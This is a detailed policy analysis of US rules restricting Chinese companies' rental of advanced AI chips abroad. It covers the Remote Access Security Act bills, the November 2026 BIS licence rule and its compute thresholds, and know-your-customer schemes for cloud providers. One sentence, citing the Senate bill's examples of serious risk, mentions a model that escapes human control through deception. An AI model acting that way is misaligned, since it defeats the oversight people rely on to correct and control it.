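Four senators, two from each party, introduced a narrower bill with the same name in December 2025.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments and companies of specified countries, including companies with a parent headquartered there |
| To what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the US control list |
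| By what means | Any network connection | IaaS |
| Required risk | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives examples of serious risk, including training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, one that automates cyberattacks, and one that escapes human control through deception. These risks come from particular models, whereas BIS has mostly worried about the developer's country. Requiring a demonstrated risk could also make it hard to restrict remote access in time, because a model's dangers may not be apparent until after training.

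Both bills define remote access as access from somewhere other than where the item is. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives might fall outside that definition if they did all their work inside the data centre.

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The November 2026 rule has made the bill less urgent but not redundant.

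Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. Its sponsors say existing law stops providers from giving customer records to the government, so a provider that suspects misuse may be afraid to report it. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS.

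Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) instead describes the bill as requiring KYC checks, and Moolenaar himself said it would "require" providers to verify their users. The difference matters because a duty to check applies even to providers that would rather not know who their users are, while permission to report helps only when a provider already suspects something and is willing to lose the customer.

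### Did BIS need a new law?

The case that US export law left remote access alone starts with the 2018 Act, which lists exports, reexports and in-country transfers but does not mention remote access. BIS had also said twice that supplying computing power is none of these. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the House bill, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, says that the bill "broadens the scope" of the export control system, which suggests that the existing scope was too narrow. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", and a loophole is normally something that the law allows.

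One argument is that US export law already reached remote access through its control over chip shipments. Before anyone can rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, someone has to send it there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has always been able to license that shipment and ask what the chip will be used for. BIS took this route in November 2026 and called its new licence requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". The old condition barring Cuban or Iranian nationals from using exported computers over a network is a good precedent for it. A vote in Congress to grant a power explicitly doesn't prove that the agency lacked it, since legislators often want to settle a doubt.

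BIS has the stronger argument for chips that have not yet been shipped. Its position is weaker for chips already in a foreign data centre, where it relies on the idea in its May 2025 statement that a change of use is a transfer, even if the chip never leaves its rack. If renting gives the customer no item, as BIS said in 2009, a provider can reasonably question whether signing up a new customer transfers anything. BIS can answer that the regulations count a change in end use as a transfer, whoever holds the chip. That reading is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "transfer".

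In the November rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese customers remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls these claims "contestable". BIS can write a new condition for future shipments much more easily than it can show that the old rules already prohibited what providers had been doing under its own published advice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule considerably narrows the protection given by the 2009 and 2014 opinions without overturning them entirely.

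BIS's authority is weakest inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that have never left the country, no chip has been exported or reexported, and the rental is not an in-country transfer because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. BIS could still act against US persons who knowingly support weapons or military-intelligence work, but ordinary commercial training involves no shipment on which it could impose conditions, a gap the House bill would fill.

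## What does the US rule of November 2026 require, and how far does it reach?

The November 2026 rule requires companies to get a licence before they supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies (new § 744.24 of the export regulations). Other parts of the rule require licences for most advanced chips sent to five named countries, tighten the checks that chip factories make on their customers, and repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

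### When a company needs a licence

A company needs a licence under § 744.24 when all of these are true:

- It exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced chip, or equipment containing one.
- It has "knowledge" that the chip will be used in a data centre that provides computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
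- The data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of such access.
- The computing power is for something other than a commercial recommender system.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the rule to data centres "wherever located", which makes it much broader than Johnson's description of it as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5). A data centre in Norway needs no licence under this section to serve Norwegian companies, but its suppliers need one if it is going to rent a thousand H100s to Alibaba. Country Group D:5 had 22 members in January 2025, according to the list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. They include Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia, but the documented rentals on this scale are all by Chinese companies.

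The section covers the chips in category 3A090 of the US control list, except for high-bandwidth memory, along with the servers that contain them and related software and technology. The US de minimis rule normally exempts a small amount of controlled American content in a foreign-made product, usually up to a quarter of the product's value. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on that rule here, so a US chip is still covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger system, however small the chip's share of the price.

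"Knowledge" is judged at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in export law, it includes awareness of a high probability. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker plans to ship 2,000 H100s to the Norwegian data centre. If it knows that the operator has promised Alibaba access to half of them, it needs a licence. If the operator has lied convincingly about its customers, the server maker may not need one, but the operator would need its own licence before giving Alibaba access.

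Deliberate ignorance is no defence. BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A Chinese shareholder triggers the licence requirement only if it is the customer's ultimate parent, but a provider has to trace the shareholders to find that out.

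### Resellers, contractors and linked sites

Access can be "direct or indirect" and "to or for" a covered company. The first phrase deals with intermediaries. Datasection, for example, owns the chips that Tencent reportedly uses in Osaka, and its direct customer is an intermediary. Under § 744.24, Datasection could not rely on that fact if it knows who is using the chips. The second phrase seems to cover a contractor in a third country that rents chips in its own name and trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

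The rule's summary refers to data centres that "remotely supply" computing power, but BIS's fuller description of the licence requirement refers to access, without specifying that it be remote. If the regulation follows the fuller description, it would also cover customers who do all their work inside the data centre. Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act clearly covers them.

A provider could try to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls on the same campus would probably qualify. Sites in different countries could also qualify, because the links can be purely digital.

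The rule's reach is less clear when the customer links the clusters. A developer could rent 600 H100s from each of two unrelated providers and connect them with its own software. Each provider would see a customer well below the threshold and might not know about the other. Training one model over an ordinary long-distance connection is slower than training it in one building, but the developer could also use the clusters for separate projects.

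It is also unclear whether a provider has to add together the computing power it supplies to different customers. BIS's summary refers to supplying "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, while its description of the new section refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, the total is above the threshold, but no single customer is close to it. A cautious provider would count the total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

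### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. At about 15,800 for each H100, the number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the answer is the same.

For the newer Blackwell chips it is easier to count racks. A GB200 rack holds 72 chips and performs about 180,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second:

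180,000 × 16 = 2,880,000 TPP per rack

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

A provider could therefore rent four GB200 racks to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, but not five.

To convert the threshold into training compute, start with the speed of a cluster that is exactly at the limit. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the 16-bit speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

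A large training job might use 40% of this:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster can perform:

3 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

At this rate a run of 10^25 operations would take just over a year, and one of 10^26 would take more than ten years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic with the same efficiency could halve these times.

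The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 16 bits, but about 50% faster at 4 bits. Because a chip's TPP is its highest score at any precision, a GB300 has a TPP of around 60,000 and a GB200 about 40,000. Three GB300 racks therefore cross the threshold, even though they can do less 16-bit training than four GB200 racks, which stay under it.

The threshold has no time limit, so a company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below it throughout.

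Every contract of known size described earlier was well above this level, as the table shows. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the unidentified chips in the Malaysian servers were H100s and that the Jakarta and Osaka chips score the same as a GB200.

| Case | Number of chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with hard drives, Malaysia | 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
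| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 | 92 million | 8 |
| Tencent, Osaka | up to 15,000 | up to 600 million | up to 50 |
| Alibaba's GB300 batch from Megaspeed | 17,928 | 1.1 billion | 90 |

Whether 12,000,000 is a sensible threshold depends on what someone can do with a smaller cluster, which the later discussion of thresholds covers.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which product, video or post to show someone next. BIS exempts commercial ones, "such as those used by online retailers and social media companies", because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security.

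The exemption is narrow in one sense, because BIS is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. The rule still covers a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia only to answer chatbot queries from Indonesian users. This is a big change from the May 2025 statement, which dealt only with training models for weapons or military intelligence.

It could still exempt a lot of computing power. ByteDance's main business is recommending videos, and Alibaba runs online shops. If most of the computing power ByteDance rents in Johor serves TikTok's recommendations, much of it may need no licence under § 744.24.

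The exemption also makes the provider's job harder. To comply with the rest of the section, a provider mainly needs to know who its customer is and how many chips the customer can use, but to rely on the exemption, it needs to know what the customer is doing with those chips. Recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, and a customer could switch from one to the other overnight without changing its contract.

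### Chips that are already in the building

Most of the chips that Chinese companies were renting in November 2026 had left the factory well before the rule. BIS deals with these chips in two ways.

If a data centre starts providing more than the threshold amount to covered companies after it has received its chips, BIS treats this as a transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. For example, if the Norwegian data centre bought its H100s in 2024 for Norwegian customers and signs a contract with Alibaba in 2027, it needs a licence.

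Data centres that were already providing such access before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because they must hold the licence by then, even a provider that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Shipments already in transit have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

This is stricter than the May 2026 guidance. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance let data centres keep using their chips and did not require anyone to cut off servicing.

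The threat of future restrictions should work best on a provider that plans to grow. A company in Johor that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to apply or drop its Chinese customers. A provider with all the hardware it needs and a contract running until 2028 has less to lose, but it would still struggle to replace broken servers, and BIS could put it on the Entity List.

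### A licence for the chips, not for the service

Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers of chips, and makes their legality depend on whom the chips will serve. BIS did not create a licence for selling computing power, which explains most of the rule's limits. The distinction may not matter to the Norwegian operator deciding whether to sign with Alibaba, since the operator needs a government licence either way.

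| Situation | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to Norway for a data centre that it knows will rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba | Yes |
| The same data centre will rent Alibaba only 500 H100s and has no other covered customers | No |
| It already has its chips and begins renting 1,000 H100s to Alibaba in 2027 | Yes, for the change of use |
| It rented 1,000 H100s to Alibaba before the rule and wants to continue | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
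| It rents Alibaba chips that are outside US jurisdiction | No |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba | No |

Very few advanced chips are outside US jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS still applies the foreign direct product rule, its control on foreign-made advanced chips, to every destination. The rule can cover even a chip designed in China if the factory used American tools or software and the chip is fast enough. A Chinese provider could avoid US controls by using chips made without relevant US technology, if it could get enough of them.

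The rule also doesn't control the models that customers train. BIS has deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so a Chinese company that trains a model abroad on rented chips, lawfully or not, no longer has to comply with that control when it sends the weights home.

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of denial. Renting may therefore be easier than buying for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which would face a presumption of denial if it applied to buy H200s. John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in a statement published by the Select Committee on the CCP, saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", though the rule allows BIS to let Chinese companies rent them.

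### Data centres on American soil

A Chinese company can still rent any number of advanced chips inside the United States without a licence under this rule. Section 744.24 applies only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and the words "wherever located" don't change that. Shipping a chip from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia is an import, so it doesn't trigger the requirement.

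The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that data centres in the United States supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). It attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

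At about 40,000 TPP each, 60,000 chips total 2.4 billion TPP, or 200 times the threshold for data centres abroad. At 40% of peak speed, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days, and even 10,000 of them could finish it in less than four months.

The chips could do this, but ByteDance may be using them for something else. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, so some of the rentals may be for serving American TikTok users rather than training models for China.

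Chinese companies do most of their renting of computing power outside the United States, even though they can rent freely there. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, suggested in May 2026 that they prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. The November rule makes third countries less attractive, so it may push some customers towards American data centres. The US government could monitor them more easily there, but would have no licence application to refuse.

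Konstantin Pilz, who helped produce the 13% estimate, told Rogelberg that renting in the United States appeals to Chinese companies because it is predictable. In a report published about two weeks after the rule took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. The forecast covers data-centre leasing in general, so it doesn't show how many licences SemiAnalysis expects BIS to grant.

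### Five countries, and an exception for American companies

The rule's second licence requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within those countries, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

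The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries (D:1, D:4 and D:5), which include several Gulf and Central Asian states. BIS had merged those requirements into the worldwide one in the Diffusion Rule, which it is now repealing.

Megaspeed has companies in four of the five countries, so their inclusion is no surprise. The fifth, Brazil, is harder to explain because none of the public cases took place there. Japan is not on the list, although Tencent's chips are reportedly in Osaka. Pilz expects smugglers to respond to the licences by moving to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

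Companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply, even if it serves only Malaysian hospitals. This gives American companies a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data-centre markets.

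The exception does not apply to § 744.24. If the American company rents 1,000 H100s in its Johor data centre to ByteDance for training a chatbot, it needs a licence, just as the Malaysian company would.

BIS has also said it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. These threats give governments an incentive to check data centres in their own countries, which US inspectors can't easily do without their help.

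### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips to design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them.

US law already required chip factories and chip-packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. They can overcome the presumption in several ways, some of which depend on who designed the chip. The November rule removes some of these options when the designer is located or headquartered in a country where AI chips need a licence. Approved and authorised designers keep an easier route.

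This part of the rule has little to do with remote access, but it does prevent companies from easily getting around § 744.24 by using a factory in Taiwan. It may also affect designers with no connection to China, because Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries now face a licence requirement for AI chips.

### Was the old practice legal?

A lot of money depends on BIS's contested claims about data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. If those deployments broke the law, BIS could penalise companies for contracts they signed when its published advice said computing services were outside export controls, so the 90 days would be somewhat lenient. If the deployments were legal, the 90 days are a short deadline for ending or licensing an established business.

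Wiley Rein takes the second view. Its alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, says that before the rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS's own wording also makes its claims about the past harder to defend. It says it is "establishing new restrictions" and adding an end-use control, which would be an odd thing to say if the conduct was already illegal. BIS can reply that some earlier deployments broke older rules for other reasons, such as a false statement to the exporter or a military customer. That may be true of individual cases, but it wouldn't make ordinary commercial rentals illegal.

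Jensen Huang, Nvidia's reinstated chief executive, denied to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that remote access had been a loophole and called it "a feature of the last policy". Nvidia has an interest in this reading because it sold many of the chips. But Huang also said there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which is the best argument for the new rule. If the two are equivalent, a government that restricts one has little reason not to restrict the other.

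### A rule that BIS did not write

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed its work. Agencies often consult each other on export rules, but they don't usually announce that someone else wrote them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

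The wording may have been meant to give credit or to avoid blame. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* of 2 December, Goujon and Reynolds describe the preceding month as one of intelligence leaks, scandal and "power struggle". They see US technology policy as caught between making deals with China and firmly enforcing its controls, and expect something in between.

The timing fits that description. The administration released the rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned from Nvidia and on the day President Trump left for Asia. Trump expected to meet Xi Jinping there for the third time that year, according to Tang.

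Who wrote the rule may not matter much in court, since Commerce issued it under its own powers. It could matter more in practice, because BIS's licensing officers have to use a text that other people wrote to decide what counts as a linked data centre and which Chinese customers are acceptable. Review is case by case, so those decisions will determine whether the rule is close to a ban or mostly paperwork. A proposal before the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China.

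Commerce also issued the rule without asking for comments first, relying on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute cited by Johnson, agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. Wiley Rein, however, calls this one "long-awaited", and BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule eighteen months earlier. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts before the rule took effect, which Reuters reported they were already trying to do. But it would also have let providers point out unclear terms before they had to comply with them.

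Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences. If BIS responds by changing the threshold or the definition of linked data centres, providers may already have decided which customers to keep. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, where senators can ask why the rule leaves out data centres in the United States. Neither the Commerce Department nor BIS responded to Fortune's request for comment.

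## Can a compute provider find out who its customer really is?

Under the November 2026 rule, whether a licence is needed depends on whom the chips will serve. A provider can usually establish who signed a contract and who paid. Finding out who controls the signatory or who will use the chips is much harder. A provider that does find out may have to turn away its largest customer.

### What sign-up and billing reveal

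In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what US cloud providers knew about their customers. Commenters replied that providers did not all collect the same data but normally required an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider may learn nothing more about someone who rents one server by the hour.

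A developer that wants thousands of chips in one cluster usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that such contracts run to tens of millions of dollars, and that providers may already check these customers to make sure they can pay. But a credit check doesn't establish who is behind the customer, which is what BIS wants to know, because a newly formed company that has paid a year's rent in advance poses little credit risk wherever its money came from.

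Billing shows how much computing the customer has used. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a bill for 7 million H100-hours corresponds to roughly 10^25 operations. This total overstates the size of the final training run, because developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the compute used in the final run.

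Providers can also see the IP addresses customers log in from. An address in Shanghai is a useful warning sign, but one in Singapore proves little, since Chinese companies have offices there.

### Resellers, subsidiaries and joint ventures

A reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it out again. The provider knows the reseller's name and how many chip-hours it used, but only the reseller deals with the final customer, and it may not have checked who that is. If there are two resellers in a row, the provider depends on the records of a company it has no contract with. Datasection's arrangement with Tencent went through at least one such intermediary.

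Subsidiaries are often easy to identify. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary may have a Singaporean address and bank account, but if its shareholders are on a public register, the provider can find the parent in a few minutes. Finding the parent is harder when the shareholder is another company, registered somewhere that doesn't publish who owns companies.

A provider may know every shareholder in a joint venture and still not know who controls it. The venture might also rent chips for its own business and later let a shareholder use them, without any change in the provider's contract or bills.

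All of this can happen without anyone trying to deceive the provider. People can also conceal their ownership deliberately, and a shareholder register may not show control that comes from a loan or a private agreement. Speedmatrix, for example, reportedly pledged its whole business to Apex, a customer rather than a shareholder.

### Whom should a provider refuse?

A provider also needs to know which customers the government wants to keep out. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a two-part 2023 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared two options. The broader one was to control access for every user located in China. The narrower one was to stop US providers from supporting China's military, security and intelligence services.

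CSET advised against the broad option. BIS regarded renting as a service, so existing export law could restrict it only through the controls on US persons. A foreign provider could avoid those controls by taking Americans off its China sales team, while American companies would bear most of the burden. Providers also had no duty to record where their customers were, so BIS could hold them liable only if it later discovered that they had known. CSET thought controls would probably be ineffective until providers were required to make KYC checks.

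The narrower option would affect fewer customers but demand more of providers, because it is harder to find out whether a software company in Beijing works for the army than whether it is in Beijing. A rule about location, though, would miss a Chinese company's engineers working from Singapore.

CSET again advised against stopping US companies from renting compute to Chinese ones in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to the October 2023 controls. It argued that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, and that the argument for new controls depended partly on the scale of the problem.

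Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed appear to weaken both points. The headquarters test kept Alibaba from buying the chips but not from renting them, and the contracts were worth billions. By May 2026, Tan (2026) was arguing in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access to keep limiting China's access to frontier AI.

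### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require KYC checks, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model. They proposed an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Only a handful of models had reached that level. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

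The provider would count each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. It might warn customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much.

Counting total operations also accounts for compute that a customer accumulates slowly, which the November 2026 rule does not. A company can rent 700 H100s for five years without crossing the rule's threshold, and at 40% of peak speed those chips could perform more than 4 × 10^25 operations in that time.

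To verify a customer, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors, then check them against government registers. It would identify all the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who was subleasing it. It would also keep records of which customers it accepted and refused.

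The provider would have to report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Presence on the Entity List would be one factor, and others could include:

- directors with strong ties to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- large data transfers to or from such a country
- a request for much more computing power than current leading models need.

Reporting alone doesn't stop a training run, so Egan and Heim also recommended requiring a licence to provide above-threshold computing power to companies on the Entity List. They recommended letting the government order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, too. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought US companies would lose business and China would turn to other suppliers.

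Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that rented access allows more precise controls than chip exports do. For example, a provider can limit how much compute one customer uses. That precision is only useful if the provider has identified the customer correctly.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US government came closest to requiring cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed rules based on two executive orders, only the later of which was about AI.

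On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers for their attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added requirements to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and to check the customers of foreign resellers.

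Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The department could therefore regulate the rental itself, without showing that anyone had exported a chip. The proposal would have covered Chinese companies renting computing power inside the United States, the main gap in the November 2026 rule. But it would have left out US providers' foreign subsidiaries, and would have covered foreign providers such as Megaspeed only when they resold American cloud services.

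A US provider would have had to:

1. Collect each applicant's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
2. Establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If so, it could stop there.
3. Verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were.
4. Keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last in use.
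5. Certify every year that its procedures were up to date, and state how often it had failed to verify someone.

The proposal let providers design their own checks but required them to state when they would refuse or close an account. Foreign resellers would need equivalent procedures, and a US provider that found a reseller without them would have 30 days to end the relationship.

A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, the type of chip and how the customer protected its model weights. The duty could also have applied to an American company that invested in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits.

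However, the proposal left the model size threshold to later guidance. A report also gave the department no grounds to stop a training run. The department could ban or restrict particular customers, or accounts from a whole country, only after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model might have had to identify itself, but it could have continued training.

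### What would the checks cost?

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the rule's annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many companies the rule would affect. The lower estimate was based on 25 cloud providers, while the higher one added 1,812 telecoms resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

The estimate for each customer is more informative. The department assumed that checking a new foreign account would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 of these accounts a year. At 100 per company, the whole industry would open about 2,000 a year, which seems far too few for companies that sell online to anyone with a credit card. If one large provider opened a million, checking them would cost $39 million.

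Twenty minutes may be enough to check one person's documents, but would rarely be enough to trace a joint venture's owners through several countries. The Commerce Department also believed that many providers already collected the required information. The law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, says the proposal went further than many companies' current practice.

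The department had received 21 comments on a 2021 notice about the original order, before the AI reports were added. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but most worried about the cost, and some thought skilled attackers would get past the checks. Others warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to non-American providers. The department responded by letting providers match their checks to their risks and apply for an exemption if they had a good programme against abuse.

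The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, removing the basis for the AI reports and the reseller checks, but the identity checks for direct customers came from his own earlier order. In June 2026 Representative Moolenaar still described such checks as something the Cloud Security Act would introduce.

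### What banks have learned

Egan and Heim took the idea of KYC from banking. Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, likens the 2024 proposal to the anti-money-laundering programmes that some US financial institutions must run.

Banks' experience suggests that compliance depends heavily on enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports increased sharply, but so did customers' attempts to evade them. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts.

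A developer could split a training project between providers in the same way, but ten separate small clusters are usually worse for training than one large one, whereas ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US figure is more than 200 times the upper cost estimate for the 2024 cloud proposal. But banks have to check vast numbers of ordinary people, while Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to a few very large customers.

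The number of customers also affects how many false alarms a provider has to deal with. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers, four of which secretly belong to restricted companies. A check that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 13 cases, few enough for staff to investigate each one properly. If the provider used the same check on a million accounts, it would wrongly flag about 50,000. This is a good reason to reserve detailed ownership checks for large customers. (The error rates here are invented, and Egan and Heim give none for banks.)

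Hidden ownership has remained a problem in banking despite decades of checks. Egan and Heim report that shell companies made the rules hard for the US Treasury to enforce, and that it responded by requiring companies, from January 2024, to report who controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so cloud providers can't count on those reports to identify the owners of an American shell company.

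Banks also have two advantages over compute providers. Governments coordinate their money-laundering rules through the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publishes a list of high-risk countries, and compute has no equivalent. A large bank can usually afford to lose a suspicious client, whereas a provider that depends on one customer, as DayOne does, has a strong incentive not to investigate that customer too closely.

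### One joint venture under three tests

Even a provider that knows who owns its customer needs a rule for deciding how to treat that customer. Suppose an invented company, Harbourline, has its head office in Singapore and wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. A Chinese cloud company on the Entity List owns 45% of it, a Singaporean telecoms company owns 40%, and a pension fund owns the remaining 15%.

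Harbourline probably passes the headquarters test in the November 2026 rule, because it is based in Singapore and no shareholder has a majority. It could fail if the Chinese company has the right to appoint most of the directors. The test would also cover a Chinese majority owner that was not on the Entity List and had done nothing to alarm the US government.

BIS tried a test based on ownership share in September 2025. KPMG's *U.S. BIS suspends expansion of end-user controls* (2025) explains that the rule would have automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule covered exports, but if a government applied the same test to compute rentals, Harbourline would pass because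 the share of it owned by listed companies is five percentage points below the threshold.

A named list is the simplest test. Harbourline is not on the list, so it passes, even though its largest shareholder is.

The table shows what would happen if the Chinese company bought more shares.

| Test applied to renting | 45% Chinese-owned | 50% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | Probably passes | Unclear | Fails |
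| At least 50% owned by listed companies | Passes | Fails | Fails |
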